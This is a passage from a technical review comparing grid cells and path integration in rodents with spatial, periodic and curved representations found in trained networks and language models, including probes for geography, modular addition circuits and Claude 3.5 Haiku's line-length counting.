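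Other studies, in which the damage was less selective, show a similar association. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* studied mice with a form of early Alzheimer's disease. In a homing task, the mice left a refuge, found a food pellet in complete darkness and returned. Adult mice with the disease reached the refuge on their first contact with the wall 29 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for healthy adults. The researchers tested homing in a separate group of mice without electrodes, so they could not compare a mouse's grid cells with its behaviour.

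The tests in mice are all hard to interpret for the same reason. Experimenters judge a grid cell by plotting its spikes against the animal's true position. If the animal integrates its movements badly, its internal estimate of its position drifts away from the true one, and the plot blurs even if the grid cells still work together normally. A poor lattice can therefore result from faulty path integration as well as cause it.

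*Impaired path integration and grid cell spatial periodicity in mice* describes mice that lack part of another glutamate receptor. The mice were worse at returning home with food and at a simpler maze task in total darkness, and their grid cells lost much of their periodic firing. But pairs of neurons kept stable firing relationships in time and space, which the researchers take as evidence that the attractor was still present. Tuning to heading and running speed was normal. So the lattice can disappear from the rate maps while the network that produces it remains at least partly intact.

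A change of reference frame can also make grid cells look less regular than they are. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that grid cells in mice follow the animal's movement accurately while it path-integrates, but switch the frame in which they measure position. A map plotted only in room coordinates would mix these frames together.

One reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's article thought that the NMDA experiment was about as good as such an experiment could be, but that its results could still be explained in other ways, partly because path integration is hard to isolate in rodents. Another pointed out that researchers still debate whether grid cells perform path integration or only reflect its result. Dorrell and Whittington conceded that the disruptions are not perfectly precise, but they still think the evidence as a whole supports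 path integration. The selective NMDA experiment rules out damage to other known spatial cells more convincingly than a lesion does. But it doesn't rule out the arrangement Chu and colleagues found, because a network whose grid cells pass on the result of path integration would also perform worse without them.

### Connections between grid cells in rats

Evidence about wiring bears more directly on which cells move the pattern. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025), Vollan, Gardner and colleagues recorded hundreds of cells at a time in 16 rats and compared the spike times of 1.4 million pairs. They classified a pair as probably connected if one cell consistently fired a few milliseconds before the other.

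The attractor model predicts that heading-tuned conjunctive cells connect to pure grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. In 85 connected pairs from 12 rats, the receiving cell's lattice was shifted by an average of 26 percent of the grid spacing. The direction of the shift differed from the preferred direction by an average of 0.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 55 degrees. The predicted wiring therefore holds across the population, but individual pairs vary a great deal. Conjunctive cells also seemed to receive input from direction cells with similar preferred directions, as the model predicts.

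These results are estimates from spike timing. Vollan and colleagues did not switch off any connections to see whether the rats lost track of their position. They also describe the circuit as directing a different process, called sweeps. In many cycles of the theta rhythm, the position decoded from grid cells runs outward from the rat's location and then returns. Successive sweeps alternate between the left and right of the rat's head and average about a fifth of the grid spacing in length. A circuit that can move the pattern during a sweep could also move it as the animal walks, but the recordings don't show that it does both.

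Dorrell and Whittington suggest that the brain has two path integrators working in parallel, one that follows the alternating direction signal and another that stays closer to the animal's true heading. They say the reasons for this arrangement remain unclear.

### The mismatch between brains and trained networks

The rat recordings suggest that conjunctive grid cells shift the pattern across two dimensions, whereas band cells in the trained networks update one direction at a time. Dorrell and Whittington call these fundamentally different mechanisms and consider the discrepancy an open question.

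The brain may also use band cells upstream of its grid cells, as in the circuit model of Chu and colleagues. Krupic, Burgess and O'Keefe reported neurons with striped firing patterns in 2012, so the proposal does not require a new type of cell. But their existence doesn't show that they supply the grid cells with position information, and the shifted connections in rats fit the older model well. Silencing only the band cells would help to decide between the two models. If the band cells are upstream, the grid cells should then stop tracking position, while silencing only the grid cells should leave the band cells still tracking the animal's movement.

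The mismatch could instead come from how researchers train the networks. Chu and colleagues, among others, analysed networks that receive velocity as an ordinary input and learn to predict simulated place cells. An optimiser can do this with two rings and a set of grid units for the readout, and nothing in the task favours a single two-dimensional attractor. If this explanation is right, a trained network can match the brain's rate maps and toroidal barcode but still compute position differently.

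### What a removal test can miss

Unlike a tuning curve, ablation tests whether a computation depends on a unit. But a small effect doesn't prove that the unit is unused. Suppose a network estimates position by averaging 100 units with independent noise. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units, so removing 25 units raises the error by only about 15 percent, even though the network uses all 100. If a network has two complete copies of the same code, removing either copy might have no visible effect, but removing both would leave the network unable to track position. Researchers can look for such redundancy by removing groups of units together as well as separately.

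A large effect can be misleading too. Each unit in a recurrent network excites or inhibits others, so silencing many at once can push the remaining units into patterns of activity that never occurred in training. The network may then fail because excitation and inhibition are out of balance, even if the removed units carried no information about position. Similarly, the NMDA receptors that Gill and colleagues removed from mice also help neurons change their connections, so mice without them may have other problems learning the task.

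Removing random units controls for the number of units removed but not for their activity or connection strength. Removing a highly active grid unit may do more damage than removing a nearly silent one, whatever their maps look like. A closer control would remove units with irregular maps that match the grid units in average activity and connection strength.

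## Maps of space in networks never told to report position

Most of the networks in the previous sections learned from an error computed from true positions, so their activity unsurprisingly encodes position. Other networks learn only to continue a text or to reach a goal. If one of them contains a coordinate system, it developed as a by-product of learning that task.

### Reading out position with a linear probe

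These networks have no position output to check, so researchers usually fit a linear probe. Without changing the trained network, they run it on many inputs with known positions, record the activity vector a at one layer, and find the weights W and constants b for which Wa + b best approximates the position. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in position that the probe explains. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts position perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average position.

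The researcher supplies the true coordinates when fitting the probe, so the probe may contain geometry that the network lacks. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example of a language model that has a separate direction of activity for each country and no other geographic knowledge. A probe can multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. It will place every city near the centre of its country, even though the model doesn't represent where the countries are.

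A probe may also succeed by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check for this, in which researchers give each word a random label and test whether a probe can learn those labels too. But even a probe that passes this check can pick up information the model never uses.

### Language models trained on walks through a grid

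In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer. A transformer keeps an activity vector, called a hidden state, for each word or other token of its input. Each layer updates these vectors, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

The training texts describe walks on a 4 × 4 grid, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The two-letter names of the 16 locations are random and change with every walk, so the model can work out where a location is only from the directions. There were three models:

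- **The foraging model** learned to predict the next direction and location in random walks of 120 steps.
- **The shortest-path model** received a walk that visits every location exactly once, followed by a start and a goal. It learned to output a shortest path between them.
- **The hybrid model** began as a copy of the shortest-path model and then trained on the same task with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the context.

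The foraging model generalised best, predicting the next step on 5 × 5 grids with 98.3 percent accuracy. The shortest-path model was always correct on its own task but failed completely when the context walk had a different length. It solved only 3.6 percent of paths between opposite edges of a 5 × 5 grid, which require four steps in the same direction. The hybrid was over 97 percent accurate for walks of 10 to 50 steps but averaged 42 percent on 5 × 5 grids and 17 percent on 6 × 6 grids.

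In the foraging model, a linear probe for a location's x and y coordinates had an R² of 0.15 at Layer 1 and 0.93 at Layer 8. At Layer 7, the first two principal components laid the locations out as a map. By Layers 11 and 12, the hidden states grouped locations by the moves available from them, with all the central locations in one cluster. The shortest-path model had nearly identical hidden states for locations that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. The hybrid model's hidden states formed a noisy grid that collapsed into columns by Layer 12.

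Baumgartner and colleagues call the foraging model's coordinates Cartesian because the probe's x and y directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.04. The map formed by the principal components is stronger evidence.

### When the directions stop mattering

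To learn how the foraging model computes locations, Baumgartner and colleagues gave it walks that form a loop. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", for example, the next location must be aa. At the input to one layer, they zeroed the hidden states of every direction word except the last, so that later layers could no longer use them.

When they did this at early layers, accuracy on loops of 4 to 12 steps was near zero, but it jumped to 100 percent at Layer 8. For two-step loops, which go there and back, the model needed the earlier direction only until Layer 2. Several attention heads in Layer 1 look up the location before last, which is the answer whenever a walk reverses.

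In the shortest-path and hybrid models, accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the models use two different algorithms. The foraging model builds a map and then no longer needs the directions, while the other two keep computing positions from the directions throughout the network.

The jump shows that the foraging model has finished using the earlier directions by Layer 8, but it doesn't show what the model has stored. The last direction word stays intact, and its hidden state may already contain the name of the correct location, in which case accuracy would be perfect with or without a map. The probe also peaks at Layer 8, which fits the map explanation. A more direct test would shift a hidden state along the probe's x direction and check whether the model names a different location, but Baumgartner and colleagues did not intervene along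 the probe's directions.

Exploratory data may not be the only reason for the map, because the models differed in more than the type of walk used in training. The foraging model had to complete loops, whereas the other two had to find shortest paths. The foraging model also learned from its errors at every step, while the others learned only from errors in their answers.

Another intervention gives clearer evidence about how the foraging model takes a single step. The researchers copied Layer 1's output at a direction word from one walk into a second walk with a different location and direction. In 97.4 percent of trials, the model then predicted the location one step in the copied direction from the second walk's current location. The copied vector represents a move, such as "one step south", that applies anywhere on the grid, much like the update matrix W(Δx) in the theory of Dorrell and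 colleagues.

### Agents that sense only their own movement

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents without vision to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. Each agent is an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Banino and colleagues used. A simulated sensor adds up the agent's movements and supplies its position and heading relative to the start, so the agent doesn't have to path-integrate. But it has to find the walls by bumping into them.

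In houses it had never encountered, the agent reached 95.1 percent of its goals. Its path efficiency, with failures counted as zero, averaged 62.9 percent of the maximum. When the researchers limited its memory to the most recent steps, performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about 1,000 steps.

To test what the memory contains, they copied its final state into a second agent and sent that agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85 percent for efficiency. With an empty memory it scored about 13 points lower, so the copied memory explains only part of its advantage over the first agent. The memory was equally useful for the return journey, which suggests it doesn't just store a sequence of actions. However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so its success doesn't show exactly how the first agent uses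 its own.

A separate decoding network could also reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory. Its prediction of where the agent could walk overlapped with the true free space by 32.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when the memory came from an untrained agent. Detours had largely disappeared from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera and suggest these agents can solve the task in simpler ways.

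### A language model that reads its position in the prompt

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with no special training in navigation. Each prompt described where an agent and its goal were on a 5 × 5 grid, and the model chose the next move. Martorell tested six formats for the description, including explicit coordinates, a grid drawn in symbols, and prose. The model reached the goal in 66 percent of trials with the best coordinate format and 30 percent with the best of the other formats.

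Linear probes could decode the positions of the agent and the goal, but a probe fitted to one format mostly failed on the others. The prompt contains the positions, so much of what the probes decoded may have been its wording. Martorell therefore looked for units whose activity tracked the same spatial feature in all six formats, and found 448 that tracked the agent's x coordinate, 258 that tracked its y coordinate, and 373 that tracked whether it was at the border. No unit tracked a particular square in all six, as a place cell would.

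Silencing the units that tracked x, y or the border did not reduce the success rate, which was 62 percent with those units silenced and 59 percent in the intact model. The rate was 55 percent after silencing another 286 units, whose activity predicted whether a move was correct. Each condition had only 50 or 100 trials, so a drop of ten percentage points could easily have been missed. Martorell suggests that units specific to one format are enough for the task. A test of this was inconclusive because it silenced 59.7 percent of the units, and the model stopped producing coherent actions.

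### Latitude and longitude

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for geographic knowledge that language models had learned in training. They gave the Llama-2 models 39,585 place names from around the world and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the end of each name. R² was 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. For places within New York City, R² was between 0.22 and 0.36.

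Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model encodes only which country a place is in by fitting probes without any places from one country, then applying them to that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong positions. They call this weak evidence that the model has geographic coordinates of its own.

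*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors. These summarise which words tend to appear near a given word, and no network processes the place name in context. Probes on averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Probes on vectors for whole Wikipedia articles reached 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on the same places.

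Guessing the average position of the places in each country gives an R² of at least 0.96, so a probe can score very well without locating anything within a country. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz excluded a whole continent from fitting, the probes on both the word vectors and the language models did worse on that continent than a guess of its average position.

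The model does have some information finer than the country. After Barenholtz removed everything that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2-7B also had a lower median error than the article vectors, 758 km compared with 2,448 km. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot establish that language models have maps, but does not conclude that they lack them.

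Williams (2025) makes a more general version of this argument in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Activity can match the layout of the world by coincidence, or because it matches something else with a similar structure. In Williams's view, the match counts as a representation only if the system uses it and depends on it to succeed at a task.

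### The night sky

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 stars, constellations and other objects, using prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They predicted each object's position with a probe fitted to all the other objects. In all the models except gpt-oss-120b, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layers, and the median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The probes used only the eight principal components with the most variance, so position was a prominent part of the models' activity.

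The activity matched a sphere better than a flat star chart. On a flat chart, right ascension (the sky's equivalent of longitude) jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so neighbouring stars can end up at opposite edges. The distances between hidden states had no component that matched this jump. The researchers also found no consistent sign of a three-dimensional map that included the stars' distances from Earth.

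The test leaves out one object at a time, so a star's constellation and close neighbours usually remain in the data. As with countries, the probe might place a star correctly by recognising which group it belongs to. The prompts also make this easier, because prompts about two objects with the same neighbours have similar continuations. With more general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the map disappeared from the top eight components.

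It is also unclear what the models use the map for. When asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason, most models located most objects to within one degree, far more precisely than the probes did. One of these models was gpt-oss-120b, in which the map was hard to find. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the map, and they leave its role open.

### Intervening along the probed direction

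The best response to doubts about a probe is to change the activity along the direction it found and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this for a position in time, a person's year of birth. They gave Llama-2-7B a name followed by "was born in 19" and read the predicted decade from the next digit. They then replaced one person's activity along the probe's direction with another person's. If a₁ and a₂ are the two activity vectors and v is the direction, the new activity is

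a₁ + (v·a₂ − v·a₁)v.

If the model uses v for the year of birth, the predicted decade should move towards the second person's. The next table gives the squared errors for three ways of choosing v. The decoding errors were measured on the data used for fitting, which makes the ordinary probe look better than it would on new data.

| Method | Error in decoding the year | Error in the decade after the swap |
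|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to make the swap work | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe was the best decoder, but its swap had no more effect than leaving the activity alone. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal component,

w = c / (s² + λ/n),

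where s² is the variance of the activity along the component, c is its covariance with the year, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose the model uses a component with s² = 4 and c = 1. Another component is almost constant, with s² = 0.000001, and by chance has c = 0.00001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10. The second component hardly affects the decoded year because its activity barely varies, but it almost completely determines the probe's direction. With the penalty that worked best for Llama-2-7B, for which λ/n is 1.25, the weights are 0.19 and 0.000008.

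Gurnee and Tegmark used a penalty of this kind but chose its strength to make decoding accurate, so the directions their probes found may not be ones the model uses. They also intervened on single neurons whose weights align with the probes. Silencing one in Llama-2-7B made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe" in descriptions of places. This is evidence that the model uses geographic information, but silencing a neuron that represents a region without encoding coordinates could have the same effect.

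In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on spatial representations in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. This affected both next-word prediction and a task that requires geographic knowledge. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) studies descriptions of spatial layouts, among other things. Moving activity along the directions found in that paper raised or lowered the probability of the correct word, most strongly in the middle layers.

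If altering some activity changes a model's performance, the model depends on that activity, but disturbing almost any important direction can make a model worse. The evidence for a map would be stronger if replacing the latitude component of the model's representation of Rome with Oslo's made the model answer as if Rome were as far north as Oslo.

### Whether anyone looked for periodic tuning

None of the studies of navigation or static maps tested for the periodic tuning of grid cells. The table also includes a recurrent network trained to predict its next sensory input, which researchers did test for this tuning.

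| Study | What the researchers looked for | Hexagonal or other periodic tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | x and y coordinates, principal components | Not examined |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Floor plans, past positions, collisions | Not examined, left for future work |
| Martorell | Single squares, x and y coordinates, borders | Not examined |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Latitude and longitude | Not examined, though they suggest grid cells as inspiration |
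| Berdnikov and Liokumovich | Position on a sphere or a flat chart | Not examined |
| *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* | Grid scores and place fields | Tested and found |

A successful linear probe doesn't rule out a periodic code. Suppose three units encode the columns 0 to 3 of a 4 × 4 grid with waves that repeat every four columns or every two:

| Column x | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
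|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The formula x = 1.5 − A − B − 0.5C gives the correct column every time, so a linear probe would have an R² of 1. On such a small grid, a high R² is compatible with both a periodic code and an ordinary coordinate axis. To tell these apart, researchers would need larger grids, on which a pattern can repeat several times, and rate maps of individual units or directions. Language models contain periodic codes for numbers, so a periodic code for space is plausible.

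The sensory-prediction network shows that hexagonal tuning can arise without training a network to report position. It receives a noisy, incomplete observation along with its turning and speed, and learns to predict the next observation. Nearby places produce similar observations, so the input carries information about position, but only indirectly. The grid-like units, most of which receive no outside input, have an average grid spacing of 25.6 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide, which is wide enough for the pattern to repeat many times.

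The researchers counted a unit as grid-like if its grid score was above 0.3, a cutoff that smooth noise can also exceed. The count fell from 58 to 3 when they removed the rule that each unit's outgoing connections must be all excitatory or all inhibitory. This suggests that the rule helps produce the lattice, although the count also varies widely between random seeds.

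## Periodic and curved codes for counting and arithmetic

The studies of spatial maps in language models did not test for periodic tuning, but researchers have found periodic or curved codes in transformers for other quantities, such as numbers, weekdays and the position of a word in a line of text. These quantities have one dimension, so their codes cannot be hexagonal, but the codes can resemble a grid code in other ways, such as by combining several periods or by using the same operation for a step from any starting point.

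### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct output is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first, and answered the others almost perfectly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

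The trained network represents each number as a set of angles. A clock face with 12 numbers is enough to illustrate the method. Each number n gets the angle 30n degrees, so 12 steps make a full circle. Adding 8 and 7 means adding 240° and 210°, which gives 450°. This is the same as 90°, the angle of 3. The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles, which combine by the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
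sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 240° and 210°, the first line gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over a few frequencies k. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer.

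The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The wave with k = 14 repeats about every 8.07 numbers, so on this wave an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The other waves repeat every 3.23, 2.76, 2.69 and 2.17 numbers. If all five waves have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores 1.4. Combining grid modules resolves the ambiguity of a single module in much the same way.

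Both the network's weights and its neurons' activity support this account. The embedding matrix, which holds the network's vector for each number, had strong Fourier components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the layer after attention, a simple periodic function of one frequency explained over 85 percent of the variance in activity. The neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the output only through the sine and cosine of its own frequency.

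Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. They also removed ten directions from the neurons' activity, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each key frequency. This raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Together, these tests are stronger than the ablations of grid units in the earlier section because they also show that the network can do the task with the periodic code alone.

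Networks trained on the same task can use different numbers of frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, one-layer networks without attention used all of them, and changing the training settings led to different circuits.

Researchers can also miss a periodic code by plotting activity against the wrong variable. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms and found a few clear waves. With remainders after division by 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Since 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, multiplying 2 by 6 amounts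 to adding the exponents 2 and 3. Both 3⁵ and 2 × 6 = 12 leave 5.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn ordinary addition, in which sums do not wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models, including GPT-J, add two numbers below 100. In GPT-J's hidden states, they found strong Fourier components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a component that increased steadily from 0 to 99. They therefore modelled the hidden state for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this code a generalised helix, because a point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix.

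To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave the model a problem such as 31 + 45 and replaced its hidden state for 31 with the fitted helix for another number, such as 27. They then measured how much the model's score for the new answer, 72, increased. The next table compares this replacement with others, using the best layer for each.

| Replacement for the hidden state | Increase in the new answer's score |
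|---|---|
| The full hidden state for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the principal components on addition even though they capture more variance than any other nine directions, which suggests that the helix isolates what GPT-J uses for addition. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and that helix had no causal effect. On three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the hidden states probably contain structure that the helix misses.

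The helix is less efficient than a grid code. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 repeat together every 10 numbers, so 27 and 37 have identical angles on all three. The model needs the circle with period 100 or the straight line to tell them apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the arrangement to decimal digits.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that the model combines the helices using the same trigonometric identities as the small transformer, but they could not isolate this step.

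### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular codes without choosing a variable in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and plotted the activity that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for months and for twentieth-century years. The researchers found these circles by eye, but an automatic score also ranked the three groups 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

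Engels and colleagues then tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activity to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with the other day's. They concluded that the models use the circles for modular addition.

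Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, does the addition outside the circle of months. To find what month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied activity from questions about months into plain addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, sometimes with an extra 100, in over 60 percent of cases. A circle with a period of 12 cannot distinguish 14 from 2, so the model must store the sum in another form. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and 28 neurons in one layer that compute the sum, with separate groups for each period. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers later.

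The two intervention results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the day at the start of the calculation, so their experiment shows that the models get the day from the circle, but not that they add by moving around it.

It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activity slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Clock times shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

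Gupta and colleagues also moved the activity steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states. Weekdays have only seven values, so codes for continuous quantities may behave differently. But a smooth curve through a few points is not evidence that the model uses the positions between them.

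### Keeping count of characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed line width, so a model trained to predict such text has to learn where lines break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. Anthropic first published the study online in October 2025.

The model receives tokens, which are words or parts of words, with no indication of how many characters each contains. To find its position in a line, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. This is path integration in one dimension, with each token as a step of known length and each line break as a landmark that resets the count to zero. In one test sentence, the current line has 42 characters and the earlier lines imply a limit of 50. Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46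 characters, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before writing "aluminum".

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and examined the model's hidden states. When they averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions, which captured 95 percent of the variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the curve is not straight. The researchers call the curve a manifold, a general term for curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes that look flat up close. This manifold is one-dimensional because only the count changes along it.

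Gurnee and colleagues also had a dictionary of 10 million features, similar to the one that Engels and colleagues used. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count, as in making a rate map. Ten features had smooth tuning curves. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells on a track, because each covers one stretch of the line and neighbouring stretches overlap. The stretches get longer towards the end of the line. For most counts, two or three features are active, and their relative activity gives the position between their peaks accurately enough to reconstruct the whole curve.

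### Why the curve has ripples

Ideally, nearby counts would have similar vectors and distant counts unrelated ones, but this would take many dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the best approximation in fewer dimensions for counts arranged in a circle. The similarity between two positions depends only on the displacement between them, so the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are waves, as in the pattern-formation theory of Sorscher and colleagues. The best approximation keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues.

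Suppose it keeps a constant and the two longest waves, with equal strength in each of the five dimensions. The similarity between two positions an angle θ apart is then (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5:

| Angle between positions | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 72° | 0 |
| 108° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 |
| 180° | 0.2 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again. The model's vectors for different counts have the same kind of ripples, and waves describe the real curve almost as well as principal components do.

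These ripples are not a grid code, because each counting feature has one main peak and, in the idealised version, the longest wave spans the entire range. The same is true of the longest wave in the Fourier transform, which Burak, Brookings and Fiete contrasted with the grid code.

### How the model adds and compares lengths

Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the character count from scratch at every token, using several attention heads, whereas a recurrent network would carry a running total from one token to the next. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends only to the preceding line break, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20. Later in the line, the head attends to several recent tokens instead, and its output indicates a count of about 40, the length of eight average tokens. This estimate is lower if the recent tokens are short and higher if they are long.

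Other heads work in the same way over different distances. Each first-layer head's output lies nearly on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model also has to compare the count with the line width. Each line-break token carries the length of the line it ends, on a curve like the one for the count. An attention head multiplies each of the two vectors by a learned matrix and takes their dot product. For a single wave of frequency ω, the matrices can rotate one vector relative to the other so that the result is

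cos(ω(w − n − ε)),

where n is the count, w is the line width and ε is a fixed offset. The result is largest when the line has ε characters left, whatever its width. A straight axis wouldn't allow this, because multiplying the two numbers gives a result that keeps growing and has no peak where they match.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the model's weights. The best-matching pairs of probe vectors for the count and the line width had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After applying the matrices of one such head, the similarity was almost 1, and the best match for each count was a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such structure. The rotation resembles the update matrix W(Δx) of Dorrell and colleagues, because one linear operation shifts every position by the same amount. The model uses the shift to compare two positions, whereas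 a path integrator uses it to update a single position.

Several heads do this with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but adding the other heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases. Gurnee and colleagues liken the features that these heads activate to entorhinal cells that fire at a particular distance from a wall. Near the end of the network, the representations of the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

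### Interventions on the character count

In one early layer, removing the dimensions that hold the count greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers compared this with removing the same number of random dimensions.

They also changed the count in the test sentence from 42 to other values by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the average vector for the new count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Most studies of spatial maps in language models don't include a test like this.

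In a third intervention, the researchers changed the text instead of the activity. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted these characters into the test sentence without changing the line's length, the heads attended to them and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Pairs that disturbed the heads' attention more also tended to disturb the prediction more.

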